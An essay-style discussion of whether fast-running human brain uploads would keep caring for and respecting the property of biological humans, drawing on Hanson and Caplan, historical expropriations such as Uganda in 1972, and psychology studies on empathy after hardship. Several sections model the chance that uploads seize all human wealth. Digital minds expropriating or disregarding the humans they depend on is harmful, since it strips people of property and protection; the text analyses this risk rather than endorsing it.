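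Ties don't always weaken with time. The economist Richard Brown studied Tongan and Samoan migrants in Australia in the 1990s and found no sign that they sent less money home as the years passed. Some of that money was invested in property and businesses there, so they may have had selfish reasons to keep sending it.

The bigger drop comes with the next generation. In Pew's later surveys, roughly half of Latino immigrants had recently sent money abroad, compared with fewer than one in five Latinos born in the United States. If uploads running a thousand times faster than humans raised a new generation every 25 subjective years, the first generation that had never been biological would grow up in nine calendar days.

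Uploads could slow this drift in a way that emigrants can't. Hanson notes in his TED talk that ems could store archive copies of themselves. A society that kept scans from the day of uploading could start new copies from them at any time, and each would remember its human family as if it had seen them the day before. But employers would have to retrain these new uploads, so they might prefer to copy someone who already knew the job.

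The American colonies are a less comforting example. English settlers shared a language, a religion and a legal tradition with Britain, and many had cousins there. The colonies declared independence 169 years after the founding of Jamestown, a span that uploads at k = 1,000 would live through in 62 calendar days. The two sides fought over taxes and self-government, and hardly anyone on either side thought the other lacked minds or didn't matter. Their common origins may have helped the two countries become close allies, but that took more than another century.

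### Safety without affection

Humans could be safe among uploads that felt nothing for them. Most of us spend the day among strangers who don't care about us but don't rob us either. Love can also coexist with serious harm. People who love pugs buy them for their flat faces, which make it hard for the dogs to breathe. An affectionate upload might manage a human's life for that person's own good, or be too busy to notice that the person was in danger.

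*Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, sets out Hanson's version of this view. He argues that large-scale peace in modern societies depends far more on people being able to make binding commitments, and to check that others keep them, than on their resembling distant strangers or feeling for them. In an October 2009 post on the same blog, he compared living among superior machines to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would look for low prices, pleasant company and laws that protect property, and wouldn't care much how the locals answered a survey about their values.

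A reply to that post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, fairly objects that trading with the world economy is good, but living in one devoted to pleasing you would be far better. Someone designing an AI might realistically aim for that, but uploads would already have human motives. Having human desires is very different, as *3. Uploading* points out, from wanting other people to get what they desire, and we have locks and police because of that difference.

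Affection would still matter where the law imposes no duty. For example, a property right stops an upload from taking someone's house, but doesn't require it to call for help if the house is on fire.

### Why nobody robs the pensioners

Hanson's case for human safety rests on an analogy between retirees and biological humans living on their investments. Uploads could kill the humans and take their property, but we could do the same to our retirees and we don't. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says we hold back because robbing retirees would endanger the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and because many of us know and love some retirees. He concludes that uploads may be reluctant to rob or kill humans if the two groups use the same or closely connected systems and keep many direct social ties.

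Shared institutions help protect humans because robbing one group sets a precedent for robbing others. *If Uploads Come First* asks why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. Its answer is that short people know blond people might be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. Uploads with savings would have the same reason to worry about a government that seized human savings. Retired uploads would worry most because, like humans, they would be slow and unproductive.

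In *Retiring Humans*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a talk he gave on this to about seventy retired people. Many of them thought only empathy stopped younger people from taking their things, but Hanson thought they were missing the economic reasons. A commenter replied that robots, unlike the enemies of retirees, would have an obvious group to unite around.

I think the commenter found the weakest point in the analogy. Workers who rob pensioners today are robbing their future selves, but no upload will ever become a biological human, as Hanson admits. The line between uploads and biological humans is also much clearer than the line between short and tall people. Uploads could seize everything biological humans owned and credibly assure each other that the seizures would stop there.

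In his 1994 essay, Hanson observes that groups fight more often when geography and culture separate them, and he recommends letting uploads live and work among ordinary people. The dense em cities of his later scenario would keep uploads and humans from competing for the same space, but they would also create the separation he had linked to violence. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he again recommends mixing the two populations and treating them alike in law, so that many alliances include members of both. At a thousandfold difference in speed, mixed neighbourhoods would be hard to arrange, though mixed companies and investment funds might not be.

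Ownership gives less control than it seems to. Caplan compares humans in this scenario to General Motors shareholders, who are in charge even though they don't build the cars. But when an Econlib reader asked whether humans would control the ems, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy and pointed to how little stockholders have over public firms today. Stockholders would have even less control over managers who could do a year's work in a day.

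### Half a per cent per generation

Caplan's most serious objection concerns time. Suppose each generation of ems has a small chance, p, of seizing everything humans own, and n generations pass in a calendar year. The chance of a seizure within that year is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Caplan sets p at 0.5% and gets about 40% a year. That implies around a hundred generations a year, or ten subjective years per generation at k = 1,000, which is rather short. The table uses his 0.5% and varies the length of a generation.

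| Length of a generation (subjective) | Generations per calendar year | Chance of seizure in one calendar year | Chance in ten calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 years (one em career) | 10 | 5% | 39% |

Longer generations only delay the problem. A risk of 0.5% per generation is also not obviously too pessimistic. With 25-year generations, it means one great seizure of property in 5,000 years, and few countries have a record that good.

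Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and had never told anyone not to worry (Econlib, 2016). He was also forecasting only the em era. Caplan pointed out that his own calculation made disaster likely within the era's first year, and asked what was wrong with it.

One weakness of this argument is that it treats the risk in each generation as independent, although generations inherit laws and habits from earlier ones. A society that has respected property for a long time may therefore be safer than a new one. Caplan thinks the risk would instead rise as ems grew further apart from humans. The risk could fall in some periods and rise in others.

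Another weakness is that subjective years may be the wrong thing to count. Institutions often break when circumstances change, and in Hanson's scenario circumstances change slowly by em standards. In his TED talk, he says the em economy would grow about a hundred times faster than ours while the typical em thinks a thousand times faster. An em would therefore see about a tenth as much economic change in each subjective year as we do, and each calendar year would bring roughly a century of economic change by our standards. Over the past century, property owners in Switzerland and the United States have mostly kept what they had, while those in China and Cuba lost it. These odds are better than Caplan's, but humans would face them again every calendar year.

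### When the law failed to protect the weak

Critics of Hanson's argument often point to what happened when settlers wanted land that belonged to weaker peoples. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills of Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors then found gold there, and Congress took the land in 1877. Hanson could reply that the Sioux weren't citizens and had little access to American courts, so the case shows what happens without shared institutions.

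Uganda in 1972 is harder for Hanson to explain. The country's Asian minority used the same banks and courts as everyone else and ran a large part of its trade. Idi Amin, the president, gave them ninety days to leave and handed their businesses to his supporters. The economy suffered terribly, as Hanson's reasoning would predict, but that did not stop Amin, who benefited from the seizures. The victims were rich, few and easy to identify, as biological humans would be. If uploads running at k = 1,000 gave humans ninety days' notice by the uploads' clock, humans would have a little over two hours.

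Whether uploads would take human wealth also depends on how much there is to take. If humans owned a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth, uploads would gain almost nothing by taking it, and a politician who proposed it would have little to offer. But in Hanson's scenario humans begin with all the capital, and most ems earn too little to save. For an em on subsistence wages, a share of that capital might be worth more than a lifetime's work. Humans would be safer if they gave up much of their capital early, while uploads still remembered them well.

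### How long the law would have to last

At k = 1,000, a forty-year-old human who hoped to live to eighty would need protection that lasted 40,000 of the uploads' subjective years. The oldest surviving law code, from the Sumerian city of Ur, is only about 4,100 years old, and nobody has enforced it for most of that time. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789, and uploads would experience that many years in 87 calendar days. They would experience a period as long as the Soviet Union's entire history in 25 calendar days.

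Some arrangements do last. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to lend the money out and not to spend the last of it for 200 years. Both cities largely followed the plan, and by the end the funds held several million dollars. The money was safe partly because the sums were modest and the cities themselves were the beneficiaries. But uploads running a thousand times faster than humans would experience 200 years in 73 days, so even if they honored a commitment for that long, it would cover less than three months of a human retirement.

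Fast institutions could also correct their mistakes quickly in human time. In 1980, 103 years after the seizure of the Black Hills, the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed compensation. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. Uganda began returning Asian property on a large scale about twenty years after the expulsions. If uploads running a thousand times faster than humans took as many subjective years to start making amends for robbing them, the victims would wait between one week and five and a half weeks. Someone who had lost a house might get it back in that time, but someone who had lost a supply of insulin would probably be dead.

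## Memory of living in a body at human speed

An upload would remember having a body, so it would know without being told that someone who has run out of insulin needs help before any court can act. The machines that Critch and Lovelock imagined would have no such memories. People who have suffered tend to be more compassionate, but they can be unusually hard on others who fail to cope with something they got through themselves. A fast upload's life in a body would also become a tiny part of its past within a few calendar years, unless employers kept restarting workers from early scans.

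### What an upload would know

A person who uploaded at forty would have been hungry, caught fevers and probably sat with a dying relative. The upload would therefore know from experience, in a way no description could teach, what biological humans stand to lose.

The first uploaded minds would not know what it is like to be slower than the minds around them, because everyone they dealt with before the scan lived at the same speed. They would never have waited while faster minds settled their future. People who uploaded later, after living alongside fast minds for a few years, would remember that experience and might make better envoys for biological humans.

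*Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* describes how memory may connect knowing that someone is suffering with being moved by it. When we meet someone in a situation we have been in, we remember our own experience and feel some of what we felt then. But this depends on meeting the person, and a fast upload could go for subjective decades without noticing a human in trouble.

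Sympathy of this kind doesn't always bring understanding. When sixty women watched videos of new mothers, those who had just had a baby felt the most concern, but they were no better than childless women at working out what the mothers were feeling. DigiDave remembers hospitals, so he might be touched by his mother's account of her hospital appointment, but he could still be wrong about what frightened her.

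### Remembering pain without feeling it

When people are comfortable, they underestimate how strongly hunger, pain and fear affect behaviour, including their own. The economist George Loewenstein called attention to this in 1996, and psychologists now call it the "hot–cold empathy gap". For example, a dieter who has just eaten underestimates how hard it will be to resist cake when he is hungry.

Remembering an experience does surprisingly little to help people appreciate how it feels. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) explain that people can remember what happened and which experience was the worst, but can't bring back the feeling. Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) asked people to judge how bad it would be to use cold as an interrogation method. People who had an arm in icy water at the time judged it more harshly than people who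 didn't. Those who had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier were about as lenient as those who had never put it in.

At k = 1,000, ten minutes of an upload's time is 0.6 calendar seconds. If the experiment is a guide, an upload would lose its feel for cold or hunger almost as soon as it started running, long before it forgot any facts about them. But healthy people also know about illness without feeling it, and although this makes them underestimate how much the sick suffer, they still believe the suffering is real and pay for hospitals.

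### Getting through it and judging those who don't

Ruttan and colleagues suspected that the gap would have a worse effect on people who had overcome a hardship. Such people can't recall how bad it felt but know they got through it, so they may wonder why someone else can't.

The first test took place at a "polar plunge" near Chicago, where people jump into icy water for fun. The researchers randomly assigned 54 participants to read a story either before their plunge or within a week afterwards. In the story, a man called Pat waits in the cold for his turn, can't bear it and goes home. Those who had already jumped felt less compassion for Pat and more contempt.

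Two later studies used harder experiences. In one, 227 Americans read about a man who couldn't find work and started selling drugs. In the other, 323 people read one of three stories about a teenager at a new school: bullying drove him to attack other students, he was bullied but put up with it, or he attacked people out of grief for a dead sibling. The table gives average compassion on a scale from 1 to 7.

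| Person in the story | Readers who had been through the same hardship | Readers who never had | Readers going through it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up on the icy plunge | 3.54 | 4.60 | – |
| Sells drugs after failing to find work | 4.36 | 4.78 | 5.15 |
| Attacks others after bullying | 4.89 | 5.43 | – |
| Puts up with bullying | 5.98 | 5.68 | – |
| Attacks others out of grief | 4.15 | 4.05 | – |

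(In the last row, the hardship that readers had or hadn't been through was bullying.)

People who had been bullied judged the bullied boy who lashed out more harshly than others did, but they were no harsher on the grieving one. So they hadn't simply become stricter about violence or weakness. They were also slightly kinder to the boy who coped, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

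Perhaps people who have been through the plunge or unemployment know that it is easier than outsiders expect. To check this, Ruttan and colleagues gave students an exhausting twenty-minute memory test and asked them about an employee who couldn't finish it. Students who were still taking the test, and so were tired, rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100. Students who had taken it a week earlier also knew what it was like but were no longer tired, and they gave a rating of 42.

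Students who had never taken the test gave 47, and with about 45 students in each group, the gap between 47 and 42 is small enough to be chance. Much of the effect in this study and the unemployment study came from the kindness of people who were still struggling. The evidence that getting through a hardship makes people harsher than never facing it comes mainly from the plunge and bullying studies. No independent team seems to have repeated either one.

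Most people don't expect this harshness. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would go easier on the violent boy, 99 chose the teacher who had been bullied as a teenager. Sick biological humans might make the same mistake and take their troubles to an upload that remembered having their illness, when one that had always been healthy would be more patient.

### People who became rich

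Becoming an upload would be more like moving permanently into a higher social class than like an icy swim. In *If I Could Do It, So Can They*, Koo, Piff and Shariff (2022) compared well-off Americans who had grown up in the upper or upper-middle class with those who had risen into it. They surveyed 479 people with household incomes above $80,000, then 553 from the richest fifth of households. In both surveys, those who had risen thought it less difficult to move up in the United States (2.85 against 3.30 out of 5 in the first, 2.86 against 3.13 in the second). People who thought it less difficult also tended to feel less empathy for the poor.

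This shows one way that becoming rich could reduce empathy, but there may be others that increase it, so it doesn't show that people who became rich care less about the poor overall. The researchers also counted anyone from a middle-class home as having become rich, so many of these people had never been poor.

In another experiment, 492 people imagined being a senior vice president who had either worked their way up or got the job because their family owned the company. Those who imagined working their way up thought promotion was much easier, which predicted less empathy for an employee who had never been promoted. But the family firm may have sounded less fair, which would be a good reason to sympathise with someone who was never promoted there.

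Attempts to extend the finding beyond the United States are inconclusive. *Causal attributions of poverty* cites Russian and Estonian data in which people whose family income had risen were more inclined to blame poverty on the poor. In *The influence of class mobility on pain empathy among the wealthy*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had 39 Chinese students play self-made or born-rich businessmen while looking at pictures of a poor man in pain. Their brain responses differed between the two roles in the first third of a second, but the difference had gone by half a second.

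How uploads saw biological humans would depend a lot on whether those humans could join them. Hanson told MIT IDE that people should consider teaching their children to be willing and ready to emigrate to the em civilization. If anyone could upload cheaply, an upload might think a man dying of cancer should have left his body when he had the chance. In Hanson's scenario, employers want copies of only a few hundred people, so most humans would have no such chance. An upload ought to understand that, but might still blame them, because successful people often underestimate how much luck helped them.

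### Hardship and kindness

Other research finds that people who have suffered are kinder. In *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2016) asked 224 Americans how severely events such as illness, violence, bereavement and disasters had affected them. Those affected more severely described themselves as more compassionate, a moderately strong correlation (0.36, where 1 is perfect). More compassionate people also donated more of their survey payment to the Red Cross.

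The researchers then tried a more demanding test with 51 students. Each student overheard an actor, who was pretending to be ill, agree to stay for 45 minutes of tedious work instead of seeing a doctor. Sixteen students offered to do some of the work for him, and those who felt more compassion worked longer. Again, students with harder pasts were more compassionate.

Nobody can assign people to hard lives at random, so these links may have other causes. For example, someone who dwells on their own misfortunes may also dwell on other people's. Lim, Poulin and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs in predicting prosociality*, that the effect depends on what people think of others. They followed 1,157 Americans, who said at the start whether they thought people were basically good. Among those who did, people who had a bad year did more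 volunteering and charity work than people who didn't. A bad year made no clear difference among those with a low opinion of others. In an analysis of changes over time, the most cynical people did less charity work after a bad year. All these effects were small.

Guilt may partly explain why suffering makes people kinder. In *Guilt Underlies Compassion Among Those Who Have Suffered Adversity* (2023), Lim and DeSteno had 125 people, mostly students, record their emotions every evening for three weeks. Those with harder pasts felt more guilt and more compassion, and the guilt accounted for much of the link between hardship and compassion. The researchers suggest that people who come through hardship may feel guilty about those who fared worse. This explanation fits uploads rather well, because DigiDave would have escaped illness and old age, while BioDave, who went into the same laboratory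 on the same morning, would still face both.

Uploads would also be thinking about billions of people at once, which usually weakens compassion. According to Northeastern University's *Here's the secret to unlocking our compassion*, people feel no more compassion for many victims than for a few, and sometimes less. Lim and DeSteno found that past adversity strengthens compassion for large numbers of victims.

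Some people who have suffered are more upset by others' suffering. PsyPost reports a study in which adults with painful childhoods felt more distress when they saw others in distress, but the researchers warn that this may not make them more likely to help. An upload that found a human's pain unbearable could turn off the camera instead of helping. Grief may even have the opposite effect. In *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, people who had lost a close relative were less distressed by others' suffering than people who hadn't, and no more concerned about it.

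### Which humans would benefit

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can be kind to those in trouble but harsh on anyone who handles it badly. Ruttan and colleagues point out that someone who has been divorced may sympathise with a colleague's divorce and still condemn him for shouting at people in the office.

An upload would therefore probably feel for a human with a broken leg. It might have less patience with one who drank because of the pain or missed an appointment. Many people would seem to a fast upload to be coping badly. A woman who took a week to fill in a form for disaster relief would seem to have put it off for nineteen years. If the upload stopped to think, it would know she hadn't, but by then it would have forgotten how hard it is to fill in a form with a fever.

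Ruttan and colleagues suggest people could guard against this by recording their judgments while a hardship lasts. Someone about to upload could write down how bad the bad days are and what help they would want. An early scan would be a much fuller record, because uploads could run it and ask its opinion.

### Memories after fifty years

People remember facts much longer than feelings. The psychologist Harry Bahrick spent decades measuring how much people remember of what they learned long ago. In 1975 he and two colleagues published a study of how well nearly 400 Americans remembered their high-school classmates. Fifteen years after leaving school, people could recognise about 90% of the faces, and after almost fifty years about 70%. They did much worse when they had to recall the names unaided.

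Bahrick later tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school. They forgot a lot in the first three to six years, then almost nothing for about the next 25, even if they never used the language. He called this lasting knowledge "permastore". The people who had learned the most Spanish also kept the most. People get more practice at living in a body than at anything else, so an upload's knowledge of what bodies need should be among the last things it forgets.

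The longest interval in Bahrick's research, about fifty years, would pass in 18 calendar days at k = 1,000. Nothing is known about memory over centuries. Some of the late forgetting Bahrick found may have come from ageing brains, which an upload might not have. But people also forget because new memories interfere with old ones, and an upload living for a thousand years would form far more memories than anyone ever has.

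Much less research covers sympathy over such long periods. *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior* reports interviews with Irish adults who had suffered as children, at home or in institutions. Decades later, many said the suffering had made them more sensitive to other people's pain. However, those who had grown up in institutions often directed their help towards other survivors of institutions, because they felt outsiders didn't understand. If uploads did the same, they might save their sympathy for other uploads who remembered having bodies.

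Fathers offer a less encouraging comparison. In surveys of Dutch men, fathers of babies reported more feeling for children's emotions than childless men. But fathers of older children reported being worse than childless men at understanding what children feel, even though they had all once looked after babies and still lived with children. The surveys compared different men at one point in time, so the fathers of older children may have been different to begin with.

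### The embodied share of a life

If E is the number of years an upload lived in a body and T is the number of calendar years since the scan, the embodied share of its remembered life is:

embodied share = E / (E + k × T)

The first column of percentages below is for an upload scanned at forty that has run at k = 1,000 ever since. The second gives the lowest share that any working upload would have in a society that keeps starting new workers from the original scan and retires each one after a subjective century.

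| Calendar time since the scan | One continuous life | Lowest share among restarted workers |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 68% | 68% |
| One month | 32% | 32% |
| One year | 3.8% | 29% |
| Ten years | 0.4% | 29% |

If an upload had lived forty years in a body and then ran a thousand times faster than a human without ever restarting, it would live through about 10,000 years in ten calendar years. Its time in a body would then be as small a part of its past as the last two months are for a forty-year-old.

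Memories of living in a body could still have a large influence on an upload after they become a small share of its memories. When older people describe memories from their lives, an unusually large number come from between the ages of about ten and thirty, which psychologists call the "reminiscence bump". An upload scanned at forty would have spent all those years in a body. But the bump has only been observed within human lifespans, so no one knows whether it would still be there after ten thousand years.

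### Restarting from early scans

A copy started from an early scan would begin with its whole past spent in a body, however old the scan was. After a subjective century of work, it would have spent 40 of its 140 years in a body, or 29%. It would then retire and a new copy would take its place, so the share would never fall below 29% at any speed. At k = 10,000, workers would reach that minimum ten times sooner in calendar time than at k = 1,000.

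Averaged over the whole career, embodied life would make up about half of a worker's past. For most workers, the share might be higher. Hanson told MIT IDE that most ems would be near middle age, when they are most productive. If that means someone scanned at forty who has since lived another fifteen subjective years, the share would be 73%. If employers scanned people at twenty instead, a worker of the same subjective age would have spent only 36% of its life in a body, and the share would fall to a minimum of 17% after a century.

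Restarting would require retraining, but it would take little calendar time. An employer could train one copy for ten subjective years in under four calendar days, store the result, and start thousands of workers from it. Embodied life would make up 80% of each worker's past when it began work. When the job changed, the employer could train another copy from the original scan or train the stored worker further. Further training would often be quicker, but if every employer chose it, the embodied share of the typical worker's past would fall steadily toward the minimum.

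The minimum holds only if uploads wear out after a century or so, which is Hanson's guess about minds that nobody has observed. If uploads stayed productive for a thousand subjective years, employers would have little reason to go back to the scans, and a worker near retirement would have an embodied share of 3.8%. The most powerful uploads, whose sympathy humans would most need, might also refuse to make way for younger copies of themselves, as dictators often refuse to retire.

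An upload restarted from an old scan would remember the time of the scan as if it were recent. DigiDave, restarted from a ten-year-old scan, would want to ring his mother about the appointment he thinks she has tomorrow, and he might learn that she died nine years ago. He would care about biological humans as much as before but know less about their present lives than an upload that had kept in touch. Employers who found grief over such losses disruptive could choose to copy people with few close relatives.

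An upload would keep its embodied share for much longer if it retired to a slow speed. If it retired after a century and ran at human speed from then on, the share would still be 27% ten calendar years later.

### Simulated bodies

Most uploads would probably have some kind of simulated body, since a human brain is adapted to having one. They could make it as healthy as they liked, and few would choose to keep ailments such as toothache. Living in it would remind them of walking and eating but not of illness, and it would move at their own speed.

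An upload could also use simulation to bring back feelings that memory can't. Before voting on a hospital budget, it could simulate having flu for a subjective week, which would take ten calendar minutes. This might work, because people who were in the middle of a hardship showed the most compassion in Ruttan and colleagues' studies. But Lim and DeSteno's 2016 survey found that people whose misfortunes were more recent had slightly less empathy, possibly because they were preoccupied with their own problems. An illness that the upload chose and could end at any time would also leave out the fear, which is often the worst part of being ill.

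Uploads might hope to bond with humans by suffering alongside them, for example by simulating hunger during a famine. A 2014 experiment with 62 people suggested that strangers who go through pain together cooperate more afterwards. *Pain as Social Glue* describes two attempts to repeat the experiment, with 153 Czech and 158 Slovak students, and neither found any meaningful effect.

### Minds that never had a body

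Uploads might eventually raise children in simulation, or build new minds out of parts of old ones. These minds would have no embodied past, and employers could not give them one by restarting them. They might be more forgiving of humans as a result, because they would not remember managing perfectly well in a body themselves. Readers who had never been bullied were more forgiving of the boy who lashed out than readers who had.

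The nearest human comparison is people born unable to feel pain. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues studied twelve of them. They could judge pain from someone's face about as well as anyone else. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt, without seeing faces or hearing cries, they rated the pain lower than others did and found the videos less unpleasant. Those who were more empathetic in general rated the pain in people's faces more like others did.

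Minds that had never had a body might learn to recognise pain without having felt it if they watched sped-up film of people's reactions.
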